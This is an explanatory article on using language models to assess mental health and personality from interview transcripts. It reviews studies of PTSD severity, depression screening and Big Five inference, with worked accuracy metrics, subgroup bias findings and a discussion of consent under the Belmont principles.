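# Psychological assessment by language models: consent, the privacy of interviews and human oversight

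## How does a language model assess a person from an interview?

A language model, or LLM, is a program that has learned from large amounts of text. It can read a transcript and write an answer, a score or a judgement about it. Psychological assessment means estimating a person's mental condition, symptoms or personality from evidence such as tests, records and interviews. Clinicians do much of it by talking to people, often in semi-structured interviews, which have set questions but let the interviewer follow up freely. Researchers tried to automate parts of this work long before LLMs existed. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), general-purpose models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 entered the field around 2023. These models can attempt the task without special training for it.

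Many of the ethical disputes depend on facts about the process, such as which company receives the transcript and what a score of 44 is supposed to mean.

### From recording to decision

Kaliosis, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation*, used recordings from a health programme for people who responded to the World Trade Center attacks. During a clinic visit, each of the 1,437 participants sat in a private room and spoke to a camera, answering on-screen questions about their past, present and future and about how 9/11 had affected their lives. A research assistant guided them through the procedure, but there was no interviewer. The average recording lasted seven and a half minutes.

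The researchers then transcribed each video with Whisper, a speech-recognition program. The model receives only the transcript, without the voice or face, so any transcription errors remain in what it reads. Kaliosis and colleagues mention dropped words, invented text and missed negations as possible errors. A missed negation could turn "I can't sleep" into "I can sleep".

Next the transcript went into a prompt, the written instruction that a language model receives. The prompt also described the task, a severity scale from 0 to 4, a procedure for finding symptoms and a format for the answer. Some versions added definitions of the symptoms or a description of the study. The model returned a severity score for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD).

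With some of the models, this step also sent the transcripts outside the institution. A model with open weights, such as Llama, can run on a hospital's own computers, but GPT-5 cannot, and the researchers reached it through Microsoft's Azure cloud. Two graduate students in clinical psychology also read and scored 187 of the transcripts for comparison, and three students at the University of Texas at Dallas checked a model's stated reasons against the words of 50 speakers. A commercial product could also share data earlier, if its speech recognition runs in the cloud, and later, when the score enters a health record that other staff can open.

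The study stopped at the score, but in practice somebody has to report it and act on it. Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a second model turns the transcript into a report for experts, described in *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses*. The report lists each piece of evidence as present, denied, unclear or never assessed, and ends with up to three ranked hypotheses, or none if the interview supports none. The person interviewed does not receive the report. *SimClinician* (2025) describes a dashboard for acting on an assessment, where a psychologist sees the model's suggestion beside the evidence and accepts, adjusts or rejects it.

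*Large Language Models for Psychological Assessment* (Brickman, Gupta and Oltmanns, 2025) guides researchers through much the same stages, from collecting speech to evaluating the output. At each stage, researchers make choices that the speaker never sees and that can change the score, such as which transcription program, model or prompt wording to use.

### What the tools estimate

When a language model screens people for mental disorders, a yes means that the person should have a fuller examination. Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues (2026), in *When Symptoms Are Not Enough*, gave five models 555 interview transcripts and asked for four yes-or-no judgments on each: anxiety disorder, depression, PTSD, and any current mental disorder. The interviewers had asked about stressful experiences, coping and support from other people, but not about symptoms.

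A diagnosis is a stronger claim, a qualified professional's judgement that a person meets the criteria for a named disorder. It takes into account how long the symptoms have lasted, how far they disrupt the person's life and what else might explain them. Mohammadi and colleagues call their system's output "hypotheses" and leave it to an expert to revise them.

Symptom scoring rates the severity of symptoms without diagnosing a disorder. Kaliosis and colleagues did this for PTSD, and *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity Scores* covers people at high risk of schizophrenia, with separate scores for symptoms such as hallucinations, guilt and anxiety. Personality scoring need not involve illness. It usually uses the Big Five, the standard set of personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Low conscientiousness is not a symptom,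 but it might matter more to an employer than most symptoms would.

These categories overlap in practice. A severity score with a cut-off is a screening test. On the PTSD checklist that Kaliosis and colleagues used, for example, a common cut-off is 44. If nobody follows up a screening result, it can end up being used as a diagnosis.

Some models only read a finished interview, while others conduct it. In *The AI interviewer*, Panfilova, Bolshev and colleagues (2026) gave models a script of 54 questions about childhood, family, values, work and health, and after each answer the model decided whether to ask a follow-up or move on. The interviewer that Mohammadi and colleagues built has no script. It keeps private notes on the evidence so far and uses them to choose its next question. If the person mentions something urgent, such as self-harm, it is designed to stop the interview, give a referral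 message and alert a human. A model that conducts the interview also affects what evidence is collected, because a person may not mention a symptom unless asked about it.

Note-taking tools record a consultation and write a summary for the file. They don't assess the patient, but they hold the same recording an assessment tool would use. In *AI and the Future of Psychiatry*, the psychiatrist Correll (2026) describes a decision-support system that would use speech from the visit to update its prediction of the patient's diagnosis. A software update may be enough to turn a note-taking tool into an assessment tool, and the patient would not notice the change.

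### Prompting, fine-tuning and embeddings

*Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods on 518 interviews of about 15 minutes each.

Prompting uses a general model without further training. The researchers asked GPT-4.1 Mini to read the speaker's answers and rate each Big Five trait from 1 to 5. In a variant, they asked it to summarise the emotional tone and identify telling phrases before scoring.

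Fine-tuning trains a model on many transcripts with known scores, adjusting its internal numbers until its answers come closer to those scores. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model separately for each trait, using a method that trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the original ones unchanged.

In regression on text embeddings, the language model only converts the transcript into a long list of numbers, called an embedding (1,536 numbers in one version). Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The researchers then use 80% of the interviews to fit a standard statistical formula that weights those numbers to predict the traits, and test it on the remaining 20%.

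Researchers also combine these methods. In *LLM Questionnaire Completion for Automatic Psychiatric Assessment*, Rosenman, Wolf and Hendler (2024) had a model answer 135 questionnaire items as if it were the speaker, then trained a statistical program to turn those answers into depression and PTSD scores.

*Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* points out that fine-tuning requires very large samples, technical skill and a new model for every condition. Prompting requires only a transcript and an account with a provider, so more people can use it. Unlike the embedding method, it also produces written reasons, but these are more output from the same model. In their screening study, Zhu and colleagues warn against reading them as direct evidence of how the model reached its answer.

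### What counts as a right answer

To check a model's score, researchers compare it with a reference label. The cheapest label is a score from a self-report questionnaire. The PHQ-8 has eight questions about depression. The PTSD Checklist (PCL), in the version Kaliosis and colleagues used, has 17 items rated from 1 to 5, for a total of 17 to 85. The BFI-10 covers the Big Five personality traits in ten items. A model that matches someone's PCL score has predicted that person's answers on a form, where they may have hidden or exaggerated things.

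A structured clinical interview takes more work. In the Structured Clinical Interview for DSM (SCID), named after the American diagnostic manual, a trained interviewer works through modules of set questions, probes unclear answers and decides whether the person meets the criteria for each disorder. Zhu and colleagues took the labels for their screening study from SCID interviews. These labels still depend on human judgement, though the interview's structure makes that judgement more disciplined. Some studies use less rigorous labels, such as participants' own reports of an earlier diagnosis. "Accurate" therefore means agreement with whichever label the researchers chose, and that label may not capture the condition itself.

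For yes-or-no answers, every measure of accuracy is calculated from four counts. The bottom row of the table below uses real figures from Zhu and colleagues' study, in which 81 of 555 participants had depression according to the SCID. The other numbers are invented for illustration.

| | Depression (SCID) | No depression (SCID) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers yes | 54 | 71 | 125 |
| Model answers no | 27 | 403 | 430 |
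| Total | 81 | 474 | 555 |

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, here (54 + 403) / 555, or 82%. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the model correctly identifies as having it, here 54 of 81, or 67%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the model correctly identifies as not having it, here 403 of 474, or 85%. The base rate is the share of the whole group that has the condition, here 81 of 555, or 14.6%.

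Accuracy alone can be very misleading when a condition is uncommon. In this group, a program that answered no for everybody would be right 85% of the time, more often than the imaginary model, but would miss everyone who is depressed. The best real model in the study reached 86% for depression. Of the 125 people the imaginary model flags (top row), only 54, or 43%, are depressed.

The share of flags that are right depends heavily on the base rate. *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction* reports counts for a prompt for finding suicidal thoughts or self-injury in children's clinical notes: 50 correct positives, 45 correct negatives, 5 false positives and no missed cases. Half the notes were positive, and 91% of the flags were right. With the same sensitivity and specificity, only about 63% of the flags would be right in a group with a base rate of 14.6%.

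Scores on a scale need a different measure, usually the correlation r. Each person has two scores, the model's and the questionnaire's, and each score is expressed as its distance from the average for that measure, in standard deviations. r is the average, over everyone, of the product of the two. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means there is no linear relation. The square of r is the share of the variation in one score that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for, so an r of 0.5 accounts for a quarter of the variation.

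In their personality study, Zhu and colleagues treat correlations above 0.5 as strong evidence, 0.3 to 0.5 as moderate and anything lower as weak. These labels overstate how accurate the estimates are for a single person. At r = 0.3, the typical error is only about 5% smaller than it would be from guessing the average for everybody, and at 0.5 it is about 13% smaller. Correlation is also unaffected by constant errors, so a model that rated everyone ten points too high could still have a perfect r. Careful studies therefore also report the average size of the error.

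### Why people want such tools

The main reason to use language models for assessment is that mental health care is scarce. Mohammadi and colleagues cite estimates that more than a billion people live with mental disorders, and that only 9.1% of people with major depression received even minimally adequate treatment in 2021. Faster assessment does not add treatment, though, and may only lengthen the queue for it unless it frees clinicians' time or helps those who most need treatment get it sooner.

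Correll argues that an avatar could save clinicians time. A patient could answer its questions at home about past hospital stays and medication, then correct the result, so that the clinician could concentrate on the present complaint. In research, too, most projects lack the trained staff to conduct hundreds of in-depth interviews.

Human assessors are also inconsistent. In *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, 108 early-career clinicians rated recordings of simulated psychiatric interviews symptom by symptom, and pairs of them disagreed 35.5% of the time. Training can reduce this disagreement considerably. The two students who scored transcripts for Kaliosis and colleagues first practised on 70 interviews and then agreed almost perfectly. Yet their scores correlated with the patients' own questionnaires at only 0.44, so assessors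 who agree with each other can still differ a good deal from the patient.

Most of these systems are research prototypes, but companies have begun to build products. One of Kaliosis's co-authors co-founded a start-up that uses language-based assessment to diagnose mental health problems. Correll is developing a decision-support system and says "we are now at least cleared to sell it", but there is no evidence yet that it works better than usual care. *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026), an announcement from the UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, cites research suggesting that 37% of adults have already used an AI chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing. *Digital and AI tools in mental health care*, from the charity Centre for Mental Health, finds established evidence only for a narrower use, alongside human support and for a need that a clinician or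 support worker has already identified.

### The Belmont principles

Discussions of the ethics often start with the Belmont Report, a guide to research on human beings that a US national commission published in 1979. It sets out three principles. Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves, and protecting those who are less able to. Beneficence means avoiding harm and getting the best balance of benefit over risk. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who benefits from the results.

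All three principles apply to interview assessment, but each is hard to apply. Respect for persons calls for informed consent, and Rosenman and colleagues warn of the risk that a method like theirs assigns diagnostic labels without it. But severe depression or psychosis can weaken a person's ability to decide whether to consent, and an assessment is partly a way of finding out whether it has. Beneficence concerns the trade-off in the table of counts. If a developer makes the model more likely to answer yes, it will find more depressed people but also alarm more healthy ones, and the Belmont Report gives no rule for weighing one against the other. As for justice, 92.6% of the participants in Kaliosis and colleagues' study were men, so a clinic that used the method on women would be relying on evidence mostly about men.

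The Belmont Report covers research, not ordinary care. Kaliosis and colleagues needed participants' consent and approval from an institutional review board, the committee that checks research on people. A clinic or employer that buys a finished product and simply uses it is generally not doing research, so no such board reviews the plan, and the Belmont principles apply to the buyer only as a moral argument.

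## How accurate are the inferences, and for whom?

Published results range from no better than guessing to better than trained human readers. Much of this variation seems to come from differences in the interviews. Models are far more accurate when the interviewer asked about the thing they have to estimate than when they must infer it from talk about something else.

### Disorders and the "always no" baseline

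In their screening study, Zhu and colleagues tested Llama 3, DeepSeek, GPT-4o Mini, GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Mini against SCID diagnoses. Each model wrote two or three sentences of reasoning before each yes-or-no answer. Accuracy ranged from 49% to 86%.

GPT-4.1 Mini, the best model, was 86% accurate on depression. Only 14.6% of the participants had depression, so always answering no would have been right 85.4% of the time. The model classified roughly three more people correctly, out of 555, than that baseline would have.

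| Condition | Share who have it | Accuracy of one constant answer | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety disorder | 27.0% | 73.0% (always no) | 72% | 49% |
| Depression | 14.6% | 85.4% (always no) | 86% | 77% |
| PTSD | 22.5% | 77.5% (always no) | 81% | 65% |
| Any current disorder | 51.7% | 51.7% (always yes) | 65% | 57% |

No model did better on anxiety than always giving the same answer would. The models improved most on that baseline for "any current disorder", even though their best accuracy looks least impressive there.

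The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) deals with this problem by using all four counts: correct yes answers (TP), correct no answers (TN), false alarms (FP) and missed cases (FN).

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

This is the ordinary correlation r between the model's answers and the diagnoses, each coded as 1 or 0. It is 1 for perfect agreement and around 0 for answers unrelated to the diagnoses. If a program always answers no, TP and FP are both zero, so the formula gives zero divided by zero, which statisticians count as 0 by convention.

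The next table applies it to four invented programs, using the real numbers of participants with and without depression.

| Program | Depressed people found (of 81) | False alarms (of 474) | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always no | 0 | 0 | 85.4% | 0 |
| A | 10 | 7 | 85.9% | 0.22 |
| B | 50 | 47 | 85.9% | 0.48 |
| C | 54 | 71 | 82.3% | 0.44 |

Programs A and B have identical accuracy, but A misses seven out of eight depressed people, while B finds most of them. Program C is less accurate than the program that never reads the transcript, but is far more useful for screening. Accuracy doesn't reflect these differences because it depends mostly on results for the 474 people without depression.

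In the real study, the MCC ranged from 0.16 to 0.38 across models and conditions. The models' answers, based on the transcripts, therefore matched the diagnoses better than chance, but not by much. Even at 0.38, the answers account for only about 14% of the variation in the diagnoses.

### Did the models discount symptoms when people coped well?

Zhu and colleagues also looked at why GPT-4.1 Mini missed cases. They counted keywords in its written reasons that concerned symptoms, impaired functioning, or "protective" matters such as coping, family and friends. The reasons contained an average of 6.3 symptom words when the model missed a case of PTSD and 4.7 when it caught one. For anxiety, the reasons contained more symptom words and more protective words (1.3 against 0.7) when the model missed a case than when it caught one.

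They conclude that the model often detected the symptoms but gave them less weight when the speaker also described coping. If so, the model is at particular risk of missing a firefighter who has nightmares but goes to work, sees friends and talks things over at home.

The keyword method gives some reason for doubt. In a sample answer printed in the paper, the model explains a "no" by writing that there are no clear reports of low mood, anhedonia (loss of pleasure) or hopelessness. A plain keyword count would treat those words as evidence of symptoms. That could explain the otherwise odd finding that more symptom words went with more "no" answers for anxiety, depression and PTSD.

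Giving weight to coping is also not obviously wrong. In a regression, protective words were associated with the model answering no for depression (a coefficient of −0.78), but also with fewer actual diagnoses of depression (−0.48). For anxiety, the two coefficients were closer, at −0.53 and −0.45. The model may have been using a real clue but giving it too much weight for depression and PTSD.

### PTSD severity

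Kaliosis and colleagues asked models for a severity score instead of a yes or no, and got better results. They tested eleven models on the World Trade Center recordings and compared the scores with the responders' own PTSD questionnaires. With one fixed prompt, the correlation was 0.33 for GPT-4o mini, 0.38 for o3-mini and 0.44 for GPT-5. A better prompt raised GPT-5's correlation to 0.52. Averaging its scores with those of a much smaller model, trained specifically to predict this questionnaire, gave 0.57, the best result on the full sample.

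Kaliosis and colleagues report that careless prompting, with little context about the symptoms or the interview, can cut accuracy by up to 40%. GPT-5's average error was still about eight points on a questionnaire whose scores span 68 points.

On the 187 transcripts that the two graduate students also scored, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with the questionnaire and Llama 3.1 70B's had 0.53, compared with 0.44 for the students' scores. The students, whom the paper calls experts, had prior training in diagnostic interviewing and worked under a licensed psychologist.

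GPT-5 predicted the speakers' own answers on a form better than the students did. This is a real achievement, but the comparison can't show whether GPT-5 was better at judging PTSD. The students agreed too closely with each other to have been rating at random. They may have been judging something a little different from what the speakers ticked, such as how severe the condition would look to a clinician. Both GPT-5 and the students also had only the transcript, whereas a clinician in the room could have asked about sleep or flashbacks.

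Kaliosis and colleagues went further than most in checking construct validity, or how well a score measures what it is meant to measure. A "PTSD score" might only measure how unhappy somebody sounds. Among 705 participants who had also filled in a questionnaire on negative emotions, the model's estimates correlated at 0.63 with PTSD symptoms and 0.38 with negative emotions. The correlation with PTSD symptoms was still 0.55 after controlling for negative emotions. The estimates had practically no correlation with problem drinking (0.005).

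A harder test compared GPT-5's PTSD estimates with diagnoses in the health records. It used the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person with a diagnosis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The PTSD estimates had an AUC of 0.75 for PTSD, 0.69 for depression and 0.64 for anxiety. Some overlap is natural because these conditions often occur together, but someone who received only the score would have trouble telling PTSD from depression.

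The estimates also correlated at 0.27 with the cost of participants' mental health care at the next visit, about a year later. The quarter of participants with the highest estimates accounted for about half of the total cost.

The model adds a little to what the questionnaire already provides. After controlling for the questionnaire score, the estimate correlated at 0.13 with later symptoms and 0.09 with later costs. These links are statistically solid in a sample this large, but they account for less than 2% of the remaining variation in symptoms and less than 1% in costs. The correlation with current costs was higher, at 0.28, though people who are already in treatment may well mention it on camera. Cost is also a poor measure of need, since people who never seek help incur no costs.

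Three students checked 359 statements from Llama 3.1 70B's written reasons. By majority vote, they judged that 89% of the statements repeated something the speaker had directly mentioned and that 11% of the model's inferences were wrong. They also tried to judge whether the model had over- or underestimated severity, but their agreement was so close to chance that the researchers dropped the question.

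### Interviews that ask about symptoms

The highest agreement comes from interviews in which a clinician has already asked about every symptom. In *ADAPTS*, Vail, Cicconet and colleagues (2026) of Deliberate Solutions, a New York company, tested a system on 204 recordings of standard depression and anxiety interviews. For depression, the system uses 15 agents. Each agent searches the whole transcript for evidence of one symptom, such as insomnia or guilt, and rates that symptom.

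Agreement reached an intraclass correlation of 0.877. Like r, this measure has a maximum of 1, but it falls if one rater always scores higher than the other. The team had to give the agents extra rules from experienced raters to reach this figure, such as not counting insomnia with an obvious outside cause. A senior rater also rescored the interviews with the largest disagreements. The system's errors on these totaled 22 points, slightly less than the original clinicians' 26.

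The clinician in these recordings did the hard part by asking about sleep, appetite, guilt and suicidal thoughts and following up on vague answers, and the system then graded the answers. A high score on that task is good evidence for using a model as a second rater in a clinical trial, but it is a poor guide to how well a model can infer depression from a job interview or a chat about someone's weekend.

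### When the model asks the questions

A model that conducts the interview has to gather the evidence itself. Mohammadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Terra as an interviewer in Persian, first with simulated patients and then with real people.

The simulated patients were also language models, playing characters built from real clinical records. On 81 cases held back for the final test, the system's first-ranked diagnosis had exactly the right code in 49 (60.5%). The same model without the notepad, clinical guidance and reference tools got 42 right (51.9%). During development, the full system had reached 83.0% on 53 other cases. Part of the drop may come from the mix of conditions, since more than half of the final cases fell outside the common groups of mood, anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorders, compared with 9 of the 53 development cases.

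The simulation is somewhat circular because GPT-5.6 Terra also played the patients. A model may draw information out of a copy of itself more easily than out of a guarded or confused person.

The second test used 101 adult volunteers in Iran, of whom 49 talked to the full system and 52 to the simpler one. Two psychologists then read each transcript and decided whether it supported a diagnosis. The full system's decision on whether to propose a diagnosis matched theirs in 79.6% of cases, and the simpler system's in 65.4%.

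Mohammadi and colleagues also ran both diagnostic programs on all 101 transcripts, which is a fairer comparison. The psychologists saw no basis for a diagnosis in 58 of them, but the full system proposed one in 19 of these and the simpler system in 31. The main fault was therefore diagnosing too often, which the extra instructions reduced but did not eliminate. The full system ranked the psychologists' diagnosis first in 29 of the other 43 transcripts.

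The psychologists never met the volunteers, so if the model failed to ask about mania, neither the model nor the psychologists would find any, and their assessments would agree. The ratings give some support to this concern. The psychologists rated the full system's diagnostic questioning slightly lower than the simpler system's (3.53 against 3.68 out of 5), although they preferred the full system's rapport and conversational flow.

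### Personality

The results for personality are mostly worse. In their September 2025 benchmark, Zhu and colleagues tested prompting, fine-tuning and embeddings, and found that every correlation between the inferred traits and the speaker's own Big Five questionnaire was below 0.26. With simple prompting, GPT-4.1 Mini reached 0.25 for conscientiousness and 0.13 for agreeableness, but its correlations for neuroticism, openness and extraversion were close to zero. Asking the model to reason step by step made no real difference.

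The best correlation, 0.255 for openness, came from a fine-tuned version of RoBERTa, a small older model. Chance probably inflated it, since it was the highest of 30 correlations from six fine-tuning set-ups. Changing one technical setting moved the same method's correlation for conscientiousness from 0.22 to −0.10. Results this unstable are a poor basis for a product. Even taken at face value, a correlation of 0.25 reduces the typical error by only about 3% compared with guessing the average for everyone.

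An earlier paper from the same laboratory, *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025), found much the same. It tested GPT-4.1 Mini, a Llama model and a DeepSeek model on the individual questionnaire items. The best correlation was 0.27, for "tends to be lazy", a trait people sometimes reveal by saying outright that they put things off. For "is outgoing, sociable", the correlations were slightly negative for all three models.

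The models were very consistent, though. When the researchers ran GPT-4o Mini three times on 50 people, its trait scores barely changed, with intraclass correlations between 0.81 and 1.00. But consistent scores can still be wrong, so a buyer who tests such a tool by running it twice won't learn whether its scores are right.

More text did not reliably improve accuracy. Most correlations were below 0.06 with the first 100 words of an interview. Correlations were highest with 1,000 words, at about 0.2 for agreeableness and conscientiousness. The full transcripts, which averaged nearly 3,000 words, did not improve on this.

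### Three papers, one set of interviews

These two personality papers and the screening study are not independent evidence. All three come from Kent State University, share three authors, and report an average age of 39.4. Each also quotes a firefighter, plainly the same one, who describes delivering a baby on an early-morning call.

This also explains a discrepancy in the September benchmark, which reports 518 participants but gives counts of men and women (275 and 278) that add up to 553, as do its counts by race. The July paper reports that the laboratory recruited 555 people, of whom 518 had complete personality questionnaires. The September figures for sex and race therefore seem to describe nearly everyone recruited, not just the 518 analyzed. This error hardly affects the correlations. But the poor results for personality in the two papers come from the same set of interviews, so counting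 them as two findings would overstate the evidence.

### Longer stories and better questions

Other interviews have given better results. *FACET* (Arumugam, Parekh and colleagues, 2026) used life stories from 1,332 people aged 55 to 64 in the St. Louis area. Their personality scores came from a questionnaire with 240 items rather than ten. An open model, Mistral 7B, turned each transcript into an embedding. The researchers then trained another network on these embeddings and on counts of emotional, social and other kinds of words.

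| Trait | Correlation r | Share of variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.60 | 33% |
| Conscientiousness | 0.43 | 18% |
| Extraversion | 0.40 | 15% |
| Agreeableness | 0.27 | 7% |
| Neuroticism | 0.15 | 1% |

The openness result is as good as GPT-5's for PTSD. A life story could plausibly reveal openness, since it shows what somebody reads, where they have travelled and how they talk about ideas. However, the order of the traits may not hold generally. Arumugam and colleagues point out that in another paper on the same collection of interviews, which shares two of their authors, a fine-tuned model recovered neuroticism and extraversion best. All the figures in the table come from a single split of the data, with 266 people in the test group. On extraversion, a simple statistical method that only counted words did as well as the full system.

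A small experiment at the University of Tartu suggests that accuracy depends heavily on the questions. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash hold 20 short conversations with each of 33 people, four for each trait. The correlations with a 50-item questionnaire ranged from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion, the trait the models at Kent State had failed to infer. One of the extraversion questions, whether the person would rather be alone or call a friend after an exhausting day, is close to a questionnaire item.

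These numbers are very rough because they come from only 33 people. The 95% range around 0.58 runs from about 0.3 to 0.8. Participants rated both the model's profile and the questionnaire's at about 4 out of 5 for accuracy, and on average judged the two methods equally good, even though the methods had produced significantly different scores for agreeableness and extraversion. A person's feeling that a profile fits is therefore weak evidence that it is correct.

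### Why do symptoms seem easier than traits?

The usual comparison is between correlations of 0.5 or more for PTSD and about 0.25 for personality. It is tempting to conclude that models can read illness but not character. The Kent State interviews count against that, because there the same laboratory tried both on largely the same people. The MCC is itself a correlation, and for disorders it ranged from 0.16 to 0.38. That is a little better than the personality results, but not in a different league. (The comparison is loose, since a yes-or-no answer throws away information that a score keeps.)

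The interview's topics probably explain more. The World Trade Center responders had to talk about how 9/11 had affected their lives, which is close to asking about PTSD. In the recordings that Vail and colleagues used, clinicians asked about each symptom by name. The Kent State interviewers asked about stressful events and coping, but never about tidiness, parties or art.

Symptoms have one advantage over traits in that people can report them as events. Somebody who says "I woke up at four every night this week" has given direct evidence of insomnia. A trait is how a person usually behaves compared with other people. One story about a difficult day at work is a small sample of that behavior, and the speaker may have chosen it because it was unusual.

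The short questionnaire may also be part of the problem. With two items per trait, its scores contain a good deal of random error, which no model can predict. But this can't explain most of the gap. If only 60% of the variation in questionnaire scores reflected the real trait, the highest possible correlation would be √0.6, or about 0.77. An observed correlation of 0.25 would then correspond to a true correlation of about 0.32, which is still weak.

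### Sex, race, age and dialect

A tool that is accurate on average can still work badly for some groups. In their screening study, Zhu and colleagues found that all five models classified depression more accurately in men than in women. The gap was 9 percentage points for GPT-4.1 Mini (91% for men and 82% for women) and 17 for Llama 3 (89% and 72%). GPT-4.1 Mini had a larger gap for anxiety, at 16 points (80% and 64%). Results for PTSD were mixed, and Llama 3 was more accurate for women.

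These gaps may reflect different rates of depression in men and women rather than how the models treat women. The paper gives no base rates by sex, but depression is generally more common in women. Suppose that 25 of the 276 men and 56 of the 278 women were depressed, which matches the actual total of 81. The program that always answers no, without reading anything, would then be right for 91% of the men and 80% of the women, a larger gap than GPT-4.1 Mini's. Checking whether a model misses more depressed women would require its sensitivity and specificity for each sex.

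The same caution applies to age. Zhu and colleagues report no consistent pattern overall, but on PTSD every model was 14 to 20 percentage points less accurate for people aged 45 to 64 than for younger adults. GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy fell from 86% to 71%. The gap may only reflect a higher rate of PTSD in the older group. Only 40 participants were 65 or over, too few to draw firm conclusions about.

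All five models were less accurate on depression for non-White participants than for White participants, by 3 to 8 points. On anxiety, the gap was 13 points for GPT-5 Mini and 15 for DeepSeek, but GPT-4.1 Mini had none. Accuracy on PTSD was almost the same for both groups. The non-White group had only about 120 people and combined everyone who was not White, so a serious problem for one community could easily go unnoticed. Two models with similar overall accuracy can also differ in their accuracy for a minority, so the choice of model matters.

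*Exploring Biases of Large Language Models in the Field of Mental Health* (Schnepper, Roemmel and colleagues, 2025) reports a cleaner test, which changed only whether the patient was male or female in 30 case descriptions of anorexia and bulimia. ChatGPT-4 filled in questionnaires on each patient's behalf. It gave the male patients somewhat lower scores for mental quality of life but did not rate their eating-disorder symptoms differently. These were short written cases, not interviews, but the design rules out base rates as the explanation for the difference.

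Zhu and colleagues did not compare dialects, and the closest evidence comes from outside mental health. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave language models texts in African American English and in standard American English. The models linked speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and more negative traits, even when the texts had the same meaning. If that carries over to clinical transcripts, two people could describe the same week in different dialects and get different scores. Transcription adds another risk, because a program may mishear some accents more often than others and give the language model less accurate transcripts for those speakers.

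### Would newer models do better?

Most of the disappointing results come from models that are now old or were small to begin with.

| Study | Newest or main model | What the model worked from | Best agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, disorders | GPT-5 Mini | Talk about stress and coping | MCC 0.38 |
| Zhu and colleagues, personality | GPT-4.1 Mini | Talk about stress and coping | r = 0.26 |
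| Arumugam and colleagues | Mistral 7B | Life stories | r = 0.60 (openness) |
| Matšenas and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Its own questions about traits | r = 0.58 (extraversion) |
| Kaliosis and colleagues | GPT-5 | Talk about life and 9/11 | r = 0.57 (combined with a second model) |
| Mohammadi and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Terra | Its own clinical interview | Same first diagnosis in 29 of 43 cases |

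None of these is among the strongest models of late 2026. There is some evidence that better models are more accurate. In the PTSD study, each newer closed-weight model from OpenAI did better than the one before, although the company's open-weight model, gpt-oss, scored below the older o3-mini. On the 53 development cases of Mohammadi and colleagues, with simple prompting, GPT-5.6 Terra put the right diagnosis first in 73.6% of cases and the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 62.3%.

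On the other hand, GPT-5 Mini was not significantly more accurate than GPT-4.1 Mini on anxiety, depression or PTSD. In the PTSD study, the Llama model with 405 billion parameters did no better than the one with 70 billion. It would be unwise to cite the Kent State figures as a permanent limit on language models, but even a stronger model can't recover information that the person never gave. If an interview contains nothing about sleep, appetite or hopelessness, improving the interview is probably the way to improve the assessment.

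### What accuracy can and cannot settle

Poor accuracy is a strong argument against using a tool, because assessing people without being able to tell them apart exposes them to risk for no benefit, even if they consent. Arumugam and colleagues likewise call their own system unsuitable for hiring, health screening or any other high-stakes judgement about an individual, even though its result for openness is among the best available.

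A good accuracy result removes one objection to using a tool but leaves the others. Suppose that a future model could detect depression almost perfectly from an ordinary conversation. If an employer ran it on recorded job interviews, the applicants would still not have agreed to a psychiatric examination. They would have more to object to than if the tool were useless, because the employer would learn whether they were depressed.

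## What must a person agree to before an interview is analysed?

What makes consent valid determines whether an applicant's agreement to a recorded job interview could also cover a depression score. Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, list four core elements of consent: disclosure, comprehension, voluntary choice and authorization. Giorgi, Ryan and Kim (2026), in *RESPECT*, also require the person to be capable of deciding. Consent needs a specific purpose too, because nobody can sensibly authorize something without knowing what it is for.

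### The conditions of consent

Disclosure means telling the speaker, before the interview, that a program will read the transcript, what it will estimate, how often it is wrong and who will receive the result. A notice that "AI may help with documentation" discloses none of this. The error rate matters as much as the rest, because someone told only that a program "detects depression" may take its answer for a diagnosis. In the Kent State screening study, the best model did barely better on depression than always answering no.

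Understanding is harder to ensure, because a person can read the whole form and still be wrong about how the model works. A model may treat a remark about leaving a choir and no longer phoning a sister as a sign of social withdrawal, even if the speaker never mentioned feeling low. People may well expect it to rely on what they say explicitly.

Consent is voluntary only if refusing has little consequence for the person. Spring Health's *Understanding Assisted Provider Documentation* describes a recording service that asks client and therapist for permission at the start of every eligible session. If the client refuses, the session goes ahead as usual. This is a company's account of its own product, but whether care continues unchanged after a refusal is the right test. Subtler pressures to agree remain even then. A physician in the study by Lawrence and colleagues asked, "Who wants to say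 no to their doctor to their face?", and Giorgi and colleagues mention deference to authority and the wish to appear a "model" participant.

Capacity to consent is the ability to understand the information, apply it to one's own situation, weigh it and state a choice. It depends on the decision and the moment, so a diagnosis of depression does not by itself remove it. Consent covers only the purpose the person agreed to. A patient who lets a clinic track their recovery from depression has not agreed to let an insurer use the same scores to set a premium.

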